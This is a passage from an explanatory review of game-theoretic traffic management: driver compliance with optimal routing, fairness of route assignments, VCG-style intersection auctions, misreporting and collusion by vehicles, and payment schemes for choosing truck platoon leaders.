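| Sioux Falls | 76 | 3.82% | 13.04% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 3.04% | 19.73% |
| Anaheim | 914 | 1.75% | 19.76% |
| Chicago (simplified) | 2,950 | 2.31% | 27.29% |
| Philadelphia | 40,003 | 3.39% | 49.59% |
| Chicago region | 39,018 | 5.09% | 53.34% |

The share of drivers who must comply tends to rise with the size of the network. Sharon and colleagues attribute this to the number of routes in the best plan growing faster than the number of those routes that are also quickest for the driver. In the Chicago region, more than half of the drivers would have to comply to save an average of about a minute and a quarter on a 25-minute trip.

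These shares are also the lowest possible, since the calculation picks the drivers whose compliance helps most. Recruiting 13% of Sioux Falls drivers at random would probably not produce the same result. The method can check whether a particular group of volunteers is sufficient, but if it isn't, finding the best way to use them is computationally intractable in general.

The method also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the self-interested drivers know all travel times and settle into a user equilibrium around the compliant ones. It also assumes that traffic flows steadily, without accidents or a rush hour that builds up and fades, and that each driver either always complies or never does.

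### Drivers who comply only sometimes

Brown, Nadendla and Das (2024), in *TASR*, object to that last assumption because drivers who keep arriving later than their selfish neighbours may lose trust in the guidance and eventually leave the scheme. In their model, each group of drivers follows a recommendation with a certain probability, which represents its trust. After each trip, trust falls by a fixed amount if the group would have been faster on the route it had in mind, and otherwise rises or stays the same.

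Their algorithm offers the quickest routes first to the groups with the least trust, since those groups would probably refuse anything slower. Fully compliant drivers get whatever routes are left. In simulations of Sioux Falls, Chicago and Sydney, this reduced congestion compared with most of the well-known methods, without a large loss of trust. But the model doesn't account for drivers who fake distrust. If drivers knew how the algorithm worked, they could refuse a few slow routes on purpose to get faster ones later.

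Some drivers ignore guidance because they distrust it, not because they want to free-ride. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies evacuations, in which people who doubt the guidance take a road they know. Familiar roads often lead to the same few corridors, so these drivers can recreate the jam the guidance was meant to prevent and may get stuck in it themselves. Better information may help them more than a toll would.

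The planner in Guo and colleagues' model has to estimate how likely drivers are to comply from the routes they take. Only recommendations that differ from drivers' usual routes help with this, because a driver who is told to take the usual route will take it either way. A diversion that turns out to be slow can also make later drivers less willing to comply. On a model of the Eastern Massachusetts highways, a planner that took these effects into account achieved lower average and worst-case costs than planners that considered only the current period, even when those planners had exact information about how drivers would respond.

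In *Multi-hop Control Scheme for Urban Traffic Congestion Mitigation with Non-Compliant Users*, Farahani, Zhang and colleagues tested how much non-compliance their scheme can tolerate. The scheme assigns some drivers one or more checkpoints to pass through and lets them choose the quickest route between checkpoints. They simulated it on a small network with 19 links and about 2,000 travellers, and raised the share of drivers without a checkpoint from zero to 100%.

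With three possible checkpoints, total travel time rose gradually as fewer drivers complied. With six, it stayed close to its best level until about half the drivers ignored the guidance, and then the benefit collapsed, so an operator watching only total travel time would have had little warning.

In Farahani and colleagues' simulation, the drivers who still complied made up for those who didn't. As non-compliance rose from 10% to 50%, fewer people took detours, but the total time travellers lost by not taking their quickest route hardly changed, so each detour was longer on average. Farahani and colleagues conclude that full compliance may not be worth enforcing, but that the remaining guided drivers should get more compensation. This result is optimistic, because the simulated planner is given the number of drivers who will ignore it and adjusts the plan accordingly.

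### Vehicles that learn to count the delay to others

An automated vehicle pursues the goal its designers give it, so they could include the delay it causes others in that goal. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several vehicles learn by trial and reward in a shared environment.

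In the first experiment, 22 drivers choose between a short route, which has to yield at a junction, and a slightly longer one with priority. For the first 200 simulated days, all the drivers are human, and they all settle on the short route. Then ten of them switch to automated vehicles, which have to learn from scratch which route to take, while the remaining humans stay on the short route. Some of the automated vehicles get a reward only for a short travel time, while others also get a penalty for delaying other vehicles. To measure the delay a vehicle causes, the researchers rerun the simulation without it. In one case, a vehicle on the priority route delayed another by 21 seconds.

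Without the penalty, none of the three learning algorithms reliably found the short route. With it, some vehicles came close to the best choice after as few as 100 days of training. In the simulations with fixed traffic conditions, the average travel times at the end were:

| Reward | Automated vehicles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 62.0–65.7 seconds | 64.4–70.3 seconds |
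| Own travel time and delay to others | 56.8–59.2 seconds | 50.9–51.9 seconds |

This does not solve free-riding, however, because vehicles had nothing to gain from defecting on this network, where the user equilibrium is also the system optimum. A vehicle that took the longer route slowed itself down as well as others, and the penalty helped it learn faster which route was better for itself.

Their other experiment is closer to the two-road problem, because drivers' selfish choices differ from the best plan. It uses the street network of Saint-Arnoult, with 111 drivers, ten of them in vehicles that each learn to choose among three routes. When the reward included the delay to all drivers, total travel time fell by 5 seconds (0.02%), from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The ten learning vehicles together saved about 7 seconds, but one vehicle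 accounted for most of this and four became slower. So far, there is little evidence that such rewards help where drivers' interests conflict.

Vehicles only use a reward that counts the delay to others if somebody installs it. In the two-road example, a vehicle with this reward would stay on road A, but its owner could save 29.4 minutes by changing the setting. A toll of the same size removes that incentive, because the owner actually has to pay it. The reward is also hard to calculate outside a simulation, since nobody can rerun the same morning's traffic without one of the cars.

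### Coalitions and competing fleets

Connected vehicles could also agree to defect together, which can benefit them even when no single vehicle would gain by deviating alone. An equilibrium is called strong if no group can make every member better off by changing its choices. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* describes a simulated case in which a group of vehicles can all gain this way.

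Fifteen vehicles, ten of them CAVs, choose between a short and a long route that meet at a traffic light. At first they all take the short route, which is both the user equilibrium and the best plan. The light gives the short route 21 seconds of green in each cycle and the long route 19. If at least two vehicles use the long route, the light changes to 9 seconds for the short route and 31 for the long one. A vehicle that switches alone does not trigger the change and gains nothing. But when three CAVs switch together, their travel times fall from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57. One of the CAVs still on the short route now needs 77 seconds instead of 27, and the average for all ten CAVs rises from 48.3 to 56.6.

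The worst-affected CAV can switch routes too, which cuts its time to 53 seconds. After that, no CAV can reduce its time by changing route alone, but the CAVs' average is still 54.4 seconds, about 6 seconds more than before the coalition formed.

A marginal-cost toll might not prevent this. If the toll depends on what would happen without one particular vehicle, none of the three would be charged for changing the light, because the other two would have changed it anyway. The operator would have to charge them for what they do as a group.

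The researchers found 244 combinations of traffic and signal settings in which such coalitions could form. They also proved that none can form on this network if the light has a fixed schedule, because other vehicles on the long route can then only slow a vehicle down, so a group has no advantage over a single defector. The signal rule in the example is unusually easy to exploit, as it gives more than three quarters of the green time to a route with three of the 15 vehicles. To find a profitable coalition, a vehicle or its operator must know the travel times for all 1,024 combinations of the CAVs' choices. The researchers suggest that a large taxi fleet could calculate them overnight for a small network, but nobody has shown that this happens on real roads.

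A fleet can also improve traffic, because it has a reason to avoid delaying its own cars. *Fighting for Routes* studies route planners that each minimise the total travel time of their own vehicles. Suppose four taxi companies each own 25 of the 100 cars in the two-road example. Each company would send 20 cars along B and 5 along A. Moving one more car to B would save that car 11.4 minutes, but delay the company's other 20 cars on B by a total of 12 minutes. With 80 cars on B, the average trip takes 50.4 minutes, the same as with 20 compliant drivers. A single company that owned all the cars would choose the best plan.

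Competition for customers can undo this benefit. If one of the companies sent all its cars along B, its average travel time would rise from 50.4 to 51 minutes, but the other companies' average would rise to 52.8, so passengers who compared the four would choose the company that deviated. This fits with the result in *Fighting for Routes* that when vehicles can choose their route planner, they end up in the equilibrium with the highest total cost.

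### Is the best plan unfair?

The main objection to the system optimum is that it makes some people drive longer so that others can arrive sooner. Drivers may refuse to comply for this reason even if they don't want to exploit anyone.

*Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary et al., 2026) compares three measures of this unfairness. The first divides the longest travel time by the shortest for the same trip, which gives 60/30, or 2, for the two roads. The second divides the longest travel time by the time drivers would need if everyone chose selfishly, which gives 60/60, or 1. By this measure the plan is fair, because nobody is worse off than without it. The third, which the paper introduces, divides the average travel time by the shortest, which gives 45/30, or 1.5.

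They prove that all three measures have the same worst case, which depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. If travel times rise in a straight line, the worst case is 2. Many traffic models, including Sharon and colleagues', use a formula in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, and the theorem then gives a limit of 5. The same limit applies when the best plan is compared with selfish choice, so the best plan can leave some drivers much worse off than no plan at all.

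#### Limiting the detour

One response is to choose the best plan that sends nobody on an excessive detour. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reviews this approach, which excludes routes that are more than a fixed percentage longer or slower than the best one for the same trip. If no driver on the two roads may take more than 1.5 times as long as another, the operator can send 33 drivers along A and 67 along B. Those on B take 40.2 minutes and the average is 46.7, so the limit gives up only about a ninth of the saving.

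Su and colleagues prove that a limit on average unfairness allows a lower total travel time than an equal limit on the ratio between the slowest and the fastest driver's travel times. On the two roads, an average limit of 1.5 allows the original plan, with its average travel time of 45 minutes. But under that plan half of the drivers still take twice as long as the rest, and they are the drivers who have to be persuaded to follow the guidance.

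Even with a limit on detours, drivers can save time by ignoring their assigned route. With 67 drivers on B, a driver who switches from A to B still saves 19.2 minutes. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) therefore combines a limit on the ratio of travel times with prices that make drivers follow the resulting plan.

#### Taking turns

The other response is to have drivers take turns on the slow route. If each driver takes A one day and B the next, everyone averages the same 45 minutes, which is better than 60. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that such a rotation always exists for drivers who make the same trip. Over as many days as there are drivers, each driver can take every place in the plan once.

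One study tested a plan in which drivers take turns on the slower routes so that their average travel times even out. It used a model of Barcelona with 2,078 pairs of origins and destinations, where the best plan would cut total travel time by 3%, or 670 vehicle-hours a day. When the rotations were shortened as far as a simple method allowed, their median length was 11 days, but 5% took more than 90 days and the longest took 777. Few drivers would wait two years to recover the time they had lost. A more practical rule gives the quickest routes each day to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. This does not always make the averages exactly equal, but in the Barcelona model it removed 84% of the measured inequality within five days and 93% within ten.

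Rotation cannot help when a whole group of drivers loses. For 17.5% of the pairs in Barcelona, the average travel time was longer under the best plan than under selfish choice, so taking turns would only spread the loss among those drivers. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest allowing only plans that make no pair worse off, but leave the difficult calculation to future work. They also consider having the winners pay the losers, but doubt that people would accept this.

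Hoffmann and colleagues argue that drivers have no reason to leave the rotation, because their average travel time is shorter than in the user equilibrium. This argument would hold if the whole scheme ended whenever one driver left. But on the two roads, a driver who leaves while the others keep taking turns can use road B every day in about 30 minutes, instead of averaging 45 in the rotation or going back to 60. The paper acknowledges that a driver may gain by deviating on a single day and mentions expulsion as a possible punishment, but expulsion does not punish a driver who can still use road B.

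The temptation is probably much smaller on real roads. For 80% of the pairs in Barcelona, the quickest and slowest routes in the best plan differed by less than a minute. Many drivers might also follow the guidance because it is convenient. For the rest, the operator needs some way to make access to the quick road depend on having taken the slow one, such as credits that drivers earn on A and spend on B, or a rule that keeps some cars off B on certain days.

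## How can an intersection stop vehicles from misreporting their needs?

When a computer decides which vehicle crosses an intersection first, it cannot observe whether a driver is late for surgery or out for a drive. It has to rely on each vehicle to report how urgent its trip is, and each can benefit from claiming to be in a hurry.

Reservation-based control replaces traffic lights with an intersection manager, a roadside computer that receives radio requests from approaching vehicles and gives each one a time to cross. In the version that Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone introduced in 2004, a vehicle requests a particular time, and the manager either confirms it or proposes another. Some later versions also require each vehicle to report how urgent its trip is. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025) notes that such intersections are not yet in wide use, so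 most of the evidence comes from theory and simulation.

Suppose vehicles A, B and C are waiting in different lanes, and each needs one time slot to cross. Each slot of delay costs A 5 cents, B 3 cents and C 1 cent. The order A, B, C has the lowest total cost. A waits for no slots, B for one and C for two, which costs 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 cents.

If vehicles aren't charged for their reports, reporting a higher cost can move a vehicle forward in the order but never back, so all three report the highest number the system accepts. Identical reports give the manager no basis for choosing an order, so it has to draw lots. Each vehicle then waits one slot on average, and the expected total cost is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. C is better off than in the best order, but A loses far more than C gains.

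### Charging for the delay to others

Under the VCG mechanism, the manager charges each vehicle the delay cost that its presence adds for the others. With A present, B and C have a total delay cost of 5. Without A, B would cross at once and C would wait one slot, for a total of 1. A therefore pays the difference, 4.

| Vehicle | Own delay cost | Others' cost with it | Others' cost without it | Payment | Delay cost plus payment |
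|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

When every crossing takes one slot, each vehicle pays the sum of the costs that the vehicles behind it in the order have reported.

If B reports 6 instead of 3, it goes first and avoids its delay cost of 3, but it pays 5 + 1 = 6, so its total cost rises from 4 to 6. If C reports 4, it moves ahead of B and waits one slot instead of two, but it pays 3, so its total rises from 2 to 4. Understating doesn't help either. If A reports 2, it falls behind B, loses 5 by waiting and still pays 1, for a total of 6 instead of 4.

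The rule works for any number of vehicles and any costs. A vehicle's total is its own delay cost, plus the others' cost with it there, minus the others' cost without it. Its report cannot affect the subtracted part, so it does best under the order that minimises the sum of its own cost and the others' cost. The manager chooses the order with the lowest total reported cost, so a truthful report leads it to minimise that same sum. This holds even if the other vehicles lie, which makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. *Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that the general result requires utilities in which money simply adds to or subtracts from the other benefits and costs.

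The VCG mechanism is not budget balanced, because the three vehicles pay the manager 5 cents in total. If the manager keeps the money, B and C are worse off than under a free lottery. B's total is 4 cents instead of an expected 3, and C's is 2 instead of 1. An equal refund of 1.67 cents each would leave all three better off than the lottery.

But the refund gives C an incentive to misreport. If C reports 2 instead of 1, it stays last and still pays nothing, but A and B each pay 1 cent more, so C's share of the refund rises by 0.67 cents. The manager can avoid this by basing each vehicle's refund on something that vehicle cannot influence, such as revenue from intersections it did not use.

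### First come, first served

A manager can also ignore urgency and let vehicles cross in the order of the times they request. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) analyses this rule for two vehicles. Each vehicle knows the earliest time it can reach the intersection and the time it would like to cross, for example because it would not have to brake, but it reports only one time to the manager.

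The vehicle that reports the earlier time crosses at that time. The other crosses at its reported time or once the intersection is clear, whichever is later. A coin flip settles ties. Each vehicle aims to cross as close as possible to its preferred time, and one large deviation is worse than two half that size.

A vehicle could get priority by always asking to cross immediately. Sayin and colleagues therefore assume that regulations require vehicles to cross exactly at their allotted times, but a vehicle can still gain by misreporting. Suppose a crossing takes 4 seconds, and two cars want to cross at second 10 but could arrive by second 7. If both report 10, one crosses at 10 and the other at about 14. Either car could ensure it goes first by reporting 9.9, but the other could then report 9.8, and so on.

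The undercutting stops when both report 8. One car then crosses 2 seconds early and the other about 2 seconds late, so going first is no longer an advantage. This is the only equilibrium without randomised reports, and it is better for the pair than honesty. If each car's loss is the square of its deviation, their combined loss falls from 0 + 16 = 16 with honest reports to 4 + 4 = 8 with false ones. The manager could not have chosen these better times from honest reports, because under this rule it never schedules a car before the car's reported time.

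A car can even gain by reporting a time earlier than it can arrive. Suppose a car from the north wants to cross at 10 and can arrive by 7, while a car from the east wants to cross at 12 and cannot arrive before 11. If the eastern car reports 8.1, the northern car does best to report 8, because it would otherwise have to wait until after 12. The eastern car then crosses at about 12, as it wanted. But if the northern car doesn't expect the bluff and reports 10, the manager reserves the intersection at 8.1 for the eastern car, which cannot arrive by then.

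This situation has many equilibria, in which the northern car crosses at different times from 8 onwards. So that both cars act on the same one, Sayin and colleagues add an intermediary, which doesn't require anyone to pay. Each car tells the intermediary its earliest and preferred times, and the intermediary sends the manager the pair of reports that forms the best equilibrium. In the example, the northern car crosses at 9 and the eastern car at about 13, so each is about a second away from its preferred time.

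Sayin and colleagues conclude that no car has a reason to lie to the intermediary. They rely on the revelation principle, a theorem that lets designers redesign many games so that the players report truthfully and get the same outcome. The conclusion seems too strong, because the choice of equilibrium depends on the earliest arrival times that the cars report. If the northern car claims that it cannot arrive before 9.9, the paper's formula lets it cross at 9.9, only 0.1 seconds from its preferred time. The eastern car then has to wait until about 14. To prevent this, the manager would have to check the northern car's position and speed.

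### Vehicles that arrive later

The VCG calculation for A, B and C assumes that no other vehicles will arrive. Suppose that after A has crossed, vehicle D pulls up behind A with a delay cost of 2. If C has honestly reported 1, D goes ahead of C, which waits three slots at a total cost of 3.

Suppose C had reported 2.5. It would still have been last when the manager calculated its payment, so it would have paid nothing. But it would have crossed before D and waited only two slots, at a cost of 2 cents. The lie would have saved C 1 cent and cost D 2 cents. If the manager had charged C for D's delay, C's total would have been 4 cents, compared with 3 for reporting truthfully.

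In *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020) design a payment that includes the expected delay to vehicles that have not yet arrived. Each vehicle bids once, when it reaches the front of its lane. Vehicles cross one at a time, highest bid first. The intersection manager has to know how likely a new vehicle is to arrive in each lane and how delay costs vary among drivers. Rey and colleagues expect it to learn both by observation.

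The manager uses this information to calculate how long a vehicle would expect to wait with each possible bid. The calculation uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The state consists of three counts: the other lanes with a higher bidder, those with a lower bidder and those with nobody waiting.

Truthful bidding minimizes a driver's total cost because of how the payment rises with the bid. A vehicle that raises its bid slightly above v gets ahead of possible later arrivals with a delay cost of about v, so the manager charges it v for each second of expected waiting that the increase saves. A driver with a true delay cost of v* values each of those seconds at v*, so raising the bid is worthwhile as long as v is below v* and costs more than it saves once v is above v*. If W(v) is the expected wait, the driver's total cost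 changes at the rate (v* − v)W′(v), which is negative below v* and positive above it because waiting falls as the bid rises. The same reasoning applies to overtaking a vehicle that is already at the intersection.

Rey and colleagues give an example with three lanes, where each crossing takes one second and drivers value their time at $5 to $10 an hour. A driver who values it at $7 an hour, or 0.19 cents a second, meets one higher and one lower bidder. When the higher bidder leaves, there is a one-in-five chance that another higher bidder takes its place, so the driver expects to wait 1.25 seconds instead of 1. The driver pays 0.45 cents, of which 0.32 covers the delay to the lower bidder and 0.13 covers the delay to later arrivals.

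They then simulated a million vehicles arriving at a four-lane intersection, on average one per second. Drivers with high delay costs could reduce their total cost by exaggerating under the ordinary VCG payment, but under the new payment, honest bids were best on average for almost all drivers. The new method also predicted average waiting times to within about 0.05 seconds, while the ordinary method nearly always underestimated them.

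Vehicles had an incentive to report truthfully only when the arrival rates used to set prices were accurate. In a further test, the chances of a vehicle arriving each second were 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% in the four lanes. A simplified method that used the average of 25% for every lane gave the right incentives only in the lane where that figure was correct. A method that modelled each lane separately worked in all four, but was much slower. It took just under 0.1 seconds to calculate each vehicle's price with four lanes, more than 10 seconds with six, and over 1,000 seconds with eight. The simplified method took less than 0.1 seconds even with eight lanes.

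The more accurate method also charges drivers from quiet lanes more than those from busy lanes, because they are likely to delay a larger number of vehicles. When two lanes had a 35% chance of an arrival and two had 15%, drivers with the highest delay costs paid an average of about 0.35 to 0.65 cents, depending on the lane. Drivers may find it hard to accept paying more to use a quieter lane.

### Drivers who share a green light

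Drivers further back in a lane cannot bid in Rey and colleagues' auction, so someone in a hurry may be stuck behind a driver who isn't. Other auctions let these drivers bid too. In one, from *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (Roocroft and Rinaldi, 2025), groups of traffic movements compete for the next green light. Each group's bid is the sum of its drivers' bids, which rise as the drivers wait. The winning group pays the runner-up's total bid, split among its drivers in proportion to their own bids.

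The auction limited traffic into a congested area better than a conventional fixed-time method did. With a limit of 250 vehicles an hour, an average of 365 got through under the auction and 608 under the conventional method. But the simulation assumes that the manager knows how much drivers value their time, so it doesn't test whether drivers would bid honestly.

This way of sharing the payment rewards underbidding, although Roocroft and Rinaldi describe the earlier auction on which they build as incentive compatible. Suppose two drivers on the north–south road each value the green light at 4, and those on the east–west road value it at 5 in total. If everyone is honest, the north–south drivers win by 8 to 5 and pay 2.50 each. If one of them bids only 2, they still win by 6 to 5, and the underbidder pays 1.67. If both bid 2, they lose by 5 to 4. The green light is a public good for the drivers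 who share it, so each has a reason to let the other pay.

A true VCG payment would remove this incentive. If either north–south driver were absent, the other's bid of 4 would lose to 5, so each driver changes the outcome and leaves the remaining drivers worse off by a total of 5 − 4 = 1. Each therefore pays 1 and cannot lower that payment by bidding less without losing the green light.

### One price for everyone

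VCG payments are hard for drivers to check because each vehicle's payment depends on what would have happened without it. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai and Kawase, 2026) studies a simpler system for a road with a single bottleneck. Each vehicle chooses a preferred time slot from a list. An operator then assigns crossing times and charges each vehicle a toll that depends only on when it crosses.

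The toll is necessary even though the operator controls every crossing. Suppose drivers' preferred times are spread evenly between 8:00 and 9:00, but the road needs from 7:45 to 9:15 to carry them all. If the operator schedules drivers in order of preferred time, a driver who wants to cross at 8:12 has to go at 8:03. The driver can get 8:12 by claiming to prefer 8:18. Making the slots narrower does not prevent this, and Sakai and Kawase prove that without a toll the gain from lying never shrinks to zero.

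The toll is higher at popular times, which cancels most of the benefit of lying. Some drivers near the boundary between two slots can still gain by choosing the neighbouring one. Under certain conditions on demand and delay costs, the largest possible gain shrinks with the square of the slot's width, so halving the width cuts the gain to about a quarter. In a simulation with 720 vehicles, the gain was below 1% of a vehicle's average cost with 15-minute slots and below 0.1% with 6-minute slots. Total delay costs were 1.5% above the minimum with 15-minute slots and 0.25% above it with 6-minute slots.

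The proof assumes so many vehicles that no single one can affect the toll. This is reasonable for a busy motorway lane over several hours but not for three vehicles at an intersection, where each report can change the order and the others' costs. Exact truthfulness in a small group would require individual payments like those of the VCG mechanism.

### Reducing the benefit of a lie

An intersection can also make lying less useful without charging anyone. Suppose two cars agree by radio who goes first and must cross at least 4 seconds apart. One is 100 metres away, the other is 120 metres away, and both travel at 10 metres per second. If both report their arrival times honestly, the nearer car crosses after 10 seconds and the farther one after 14. But if the farther car reports that it will arrive in 8 seconds and speeds up to 15 metres per second, it can cross first and save 6 seconds.

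An enforced speed limit of 10 metres per second would prevent the farther car from arriving before second 12, but that car could still save 2 seconds if the nearer car believed its lie and waited. If the intersection could safely reduce the gap between crossings from 4 seconds to 2, the farther car could cross at second 12 anyway and would gain nothing by lying.

A lower speed limit slows honest drivers too, and braking distances and radio delays limit how small the gap can be. Both measures work only against lies about arrival times, so a driver who exaggerates the urgency of a trip can still gain whenever the manager gives priority to urgent trips.

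Kosay and colleagues avoid that problem by not asking about urgency. Their system changes the recorded time of a vehicle's request according to its route. The manager treats a vehicle on an overused route as if it had asked later, so it probably waits longer, which gives drivers a reason to choose another route. On the Sioux Falls test network, this closed up to 71% of the gap between selfish routing and the best plan. The absolute saving may be small, since Sharon and colleagues estimated the whole gap on that network at under 4% of travel time.

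If the system relied on declared routes, a driver could still lie by declaring a route it favours and turning off later. Kosay and colleagues' planner can instead track a vehicle through its requests at successive intersections. A tracked path is harder to fake than a declared one, but the planner cannot tell apart routes that split only further ahead.

### Income, collusion and false facts

A VCG mechanism minimises the total cost of delay, measured by what drivers would pay to avoid it, and that depends on income as well as urgency. A wealthy driver on the way to lunch may bid 5 cents, while a poorer driver who could lose a job by arriving late bids 3. Even if both bids are honest, the wealthy driver goes first. In Rey and colleagues' simulations, average waits for low bidders rose steeply once traffic exceeded the intersection's capacity. Refunds can return some of the money to poorer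 drivers, but they can't give back the time spent waiting. Karma is a credit that drivers earn by yielding and cannot buy, so it gives the rich no direct advantage.

The proof of truthfulness also applies only to vehicles that act alone. Suppose A and B belong to the same taxi company. If B reports 1.1 instead of 3, the order stays the same and B still pays 1, but A's payment falls from 4 to 2.1. The company saves 1.9 cents at the manager's expense.

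Collusion can do more harm when drivers share a green light. Suppose the two north–south drivers value it at 2 each and the east–west drivers value it at 5 in total, so the east–west drivers should get it. If both north–south drivers bid 6, they win by 12 to 5. Either bid alone would have won, so neither driver changes the outcome and the VCG payment is zero for both. A single driver could do the same by inventing a second vehicle, unless the manager checks how many cars are there.

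The manager must check other physical facts. If A is a truck that needs two slots to cross but claims to need one, it delays B and C by twice as much as the manager expects and pays 4 instead of 8. A vehicle that misstates its position may get a slot it cannot use while others wait. Cameras and road sensors can expose some of these lies, and vehicles can detect false messages by comparing them. The manager can then refuse a reservation or charge for the real delay.

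A vehicle that bids honestly may still misjudge what priority is worth, because paying to cross first is of little use if it then waits at the next intersection. Only 16.5% of the studies that Qin and colleagues reviewed deal with coordination between several intersections.

No payment rule should let a false or mistaken bid cause a crash. *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) separates safety from bidding for robots whose paths conflict. A safety controller calculates the total change in movement needed to keep the robots safe. The robots then bid for the right to change less, and pay according to the VCG rule. If one of two robots wins 75% of the right of way, it makes 25% of the correction and the other makes 75%. The shares always add up to the full correction, so a false bid changes who has to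 give way but not the total correction required. But the robots bid when the conflict begins, before they know how much effort it will take to resolve, so even an honest robot may pay too much or too little for priority.

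## Why does nobody want to lead a platoon, and can payments fix it?

Every truck in a platoon except the first drives in another truck's slipstream, which reduces air resistance and saves fuel. The first truck gets little of this benefit. Its driver also has more to do, because in a partly automated platoon the drivers behind only have to steer, while the lead driver also controls the speed for everyone.

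A leader is usually no worse off than it would be driving alone, so leading is less of a sacrifice than contributing was in the ten-agent game. But each truck would still rather follow. If two trucks both refuse to lead, no platoon forms and neither saves anything. As in a game of chicken, refusing benefits a truck only if another agrees to lead.

### How much does each position save?

*An auction mechanism for platoon leader determination in single-brand cooperative vehicle platooning* (Sun and Yin, 2021) cites a test with three trucks in which the followers saved an average of 10% of their energy and the leader saved less than 1%. *Stable and fair benefit allocation in mixed-energy truck platooning* (Bai, Ru and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which followers saved 10% to 18%, depending on the gap between trucks, while leaders saved less than 2% when the gap was over 15 metres.

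Leaders did better in some other tests. *Multi-Fleet Platoon Matching* (Johansson, Nekouei and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with two similar vehicles 3 to 10 metres apart, in which the leader saved 5% to 10% and the follower 10% to 12%. *Information Design for Behaviorally Stable Platooning* (Li and Chen, 2026) cites two-truck tests with gaps of about 6 to 23 metres, in which leaders saved 2.7% to 5.3% and followers 2.8% to 9.7%, depending on speed, gap and weight.

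A truck close behind weakens the low-pressure wake that holds the leader back, so short gaps help both vehicles. Short gaps also leave less room for other vehicles to cut in. Driving closer together therefore reduces the leader's disadvantage, but did not remove it in these tests.

On Bai and colleagues' figures, a diesel truck that follows for 300 kilometres saves about €21, which is enough to argue over. Trucks may also compete for places behind the leader, since vehicles in the middle save the most, as Sun and Yin (2021) point out in *Decentralized game-theoretical approaches for behaviorally-stable and efficient vehicle platooning*. If the trucks have different owners, some may leave the platoon or try to change places, which wastes part of the saving and disturbs nearby traffic.

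### An auction for the lead

Sun and Yin designed an auction for vehicles of the same model, whose order does not affect the total fuel saving. In their setup, the vehicles share that saving equally, so the drivers only have to settle who does the extra work of leading. Each driver reports how much it is worth to them to follow instead of lead. The driver who reports the lowest amount leads, and each follower pays the leader that amount divided by the number of vehicles.

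Suppose four drivers value following at 2, 5, 6 and 8 cents per kilometre, and all report honestly. The driver with the 2-cent value leads, and each of the others pays 2/4, or 0.5, cents per kilometre.

| Value of following | Position | Payment | Benefit after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leader | Receives 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Follower | Pays 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | Follower | Pays 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | Follower | Pays 0.5 | 7.5 |

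The total benefit is 19, apart from fuel. It would be only 13 if the driver with a value of 8 had to lead.

No driver gains by changing places. If the driver with a value of 5 reported 1.9 in order to lead, the other three would pay 0.475 each, and that driver would get about 1.4 instead of 4.5. If the leader reported 5.5 in order to follow, the driver with a value of 5 would lead, the price would rise to 1.25, and the former leader would keep 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 instead of 1.5.

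But the leader can gain by overstating its value, as long as it still leads. If it reports 4.99, each follower pays almost 1.25 and the leader receives almost 3.75, a gain of nearly 2.25. Reporting exactly 5 is worse, because the leader would then tie and draw lots for the lead, getting only 2.25 on average. Since the leader can always earn more by moving closer to 5 without reaching it, it has no best report, and the auction has no equilibrium in the usual sense.

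Sun and Yin call the auction approximately truthful because the most a driver can gain by lying when the others are honest is (m − 1)/m times the difference between the two lowest values, where m is the number of vehicles. For these four drivers, that is 3/4 × 3 = 2.25, which is more than the leader earns when everyone is honest. The maximum gain tends to be smaller in larger groups because the two lowest values are closer together. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, it averages 1.5 with four drivers and about 0.8 with ten.

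A successful lie moves money from the followers to the leader but does not change who leads, and all the followers still benefit. A lie does harm when the would-be leader misjudges the others. If it reports 5.5 because it expects the next driver to value following at 6, but that driver's value is actually 5, that driver has to lead instead, and the total benefit falls from 19 to 16.

### Why no payment rule does everything

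Sun and Yin prove that no payment rule for this problem can be efficient, truthful, individually rational and budget balanced for every set of values. A rule is efficient if the driver with the lowest value leads. Their individual rationality condition is stricter than usual because it also requires that followers never receive money and the leader never pays.

One part of the proof involves finding a price that suits everybody. If each follower in a four-vehicle platoon pays the leader a price p, the leader receives 3p. A driver with value v gets v − p by following and 3p by leading, and so prefers to follow if v is more than 4p. The driver with a value of 2 is therefore content to lead if p is at least 0.5, and the driver with a value of 5 is content to follow if p is at most 1.25.

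A fixed price of 1 would therefore work for these four drivers. But if their values were 5, 6, 7 and 8, the price would have to be between 1.25 and 1.5. At a price of 1, the driver with a value of 5 would get 3 by leading and 4 by following, so they would exaggerate their value to avoid leading.

A price that suits every group has to depend on the drivers' reports. The leader then overstates if that raises the price, and a follower understates if that lowers it. Sun and Yin also argue that charging followers different prices does not avoid the problem, because a balanced budget links each payment to the others.

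Another part of the proof starts from the Groves mechanisms, a family of truthful and efficient rules. They charge each agent for its effect on the others, as the VCG payment does, and may add or subtract any amount that depends only on what the others report.

Leaving fuel aside, the leader would receive a VCG payment of 5 cents, because without that leader the driver with a value of 5 would have to lead and would lose 5 cents. The three followers would pay nothing, since removing any one of them would not change who leads. Somebody outside the platoon would have to provide the 5 cents.

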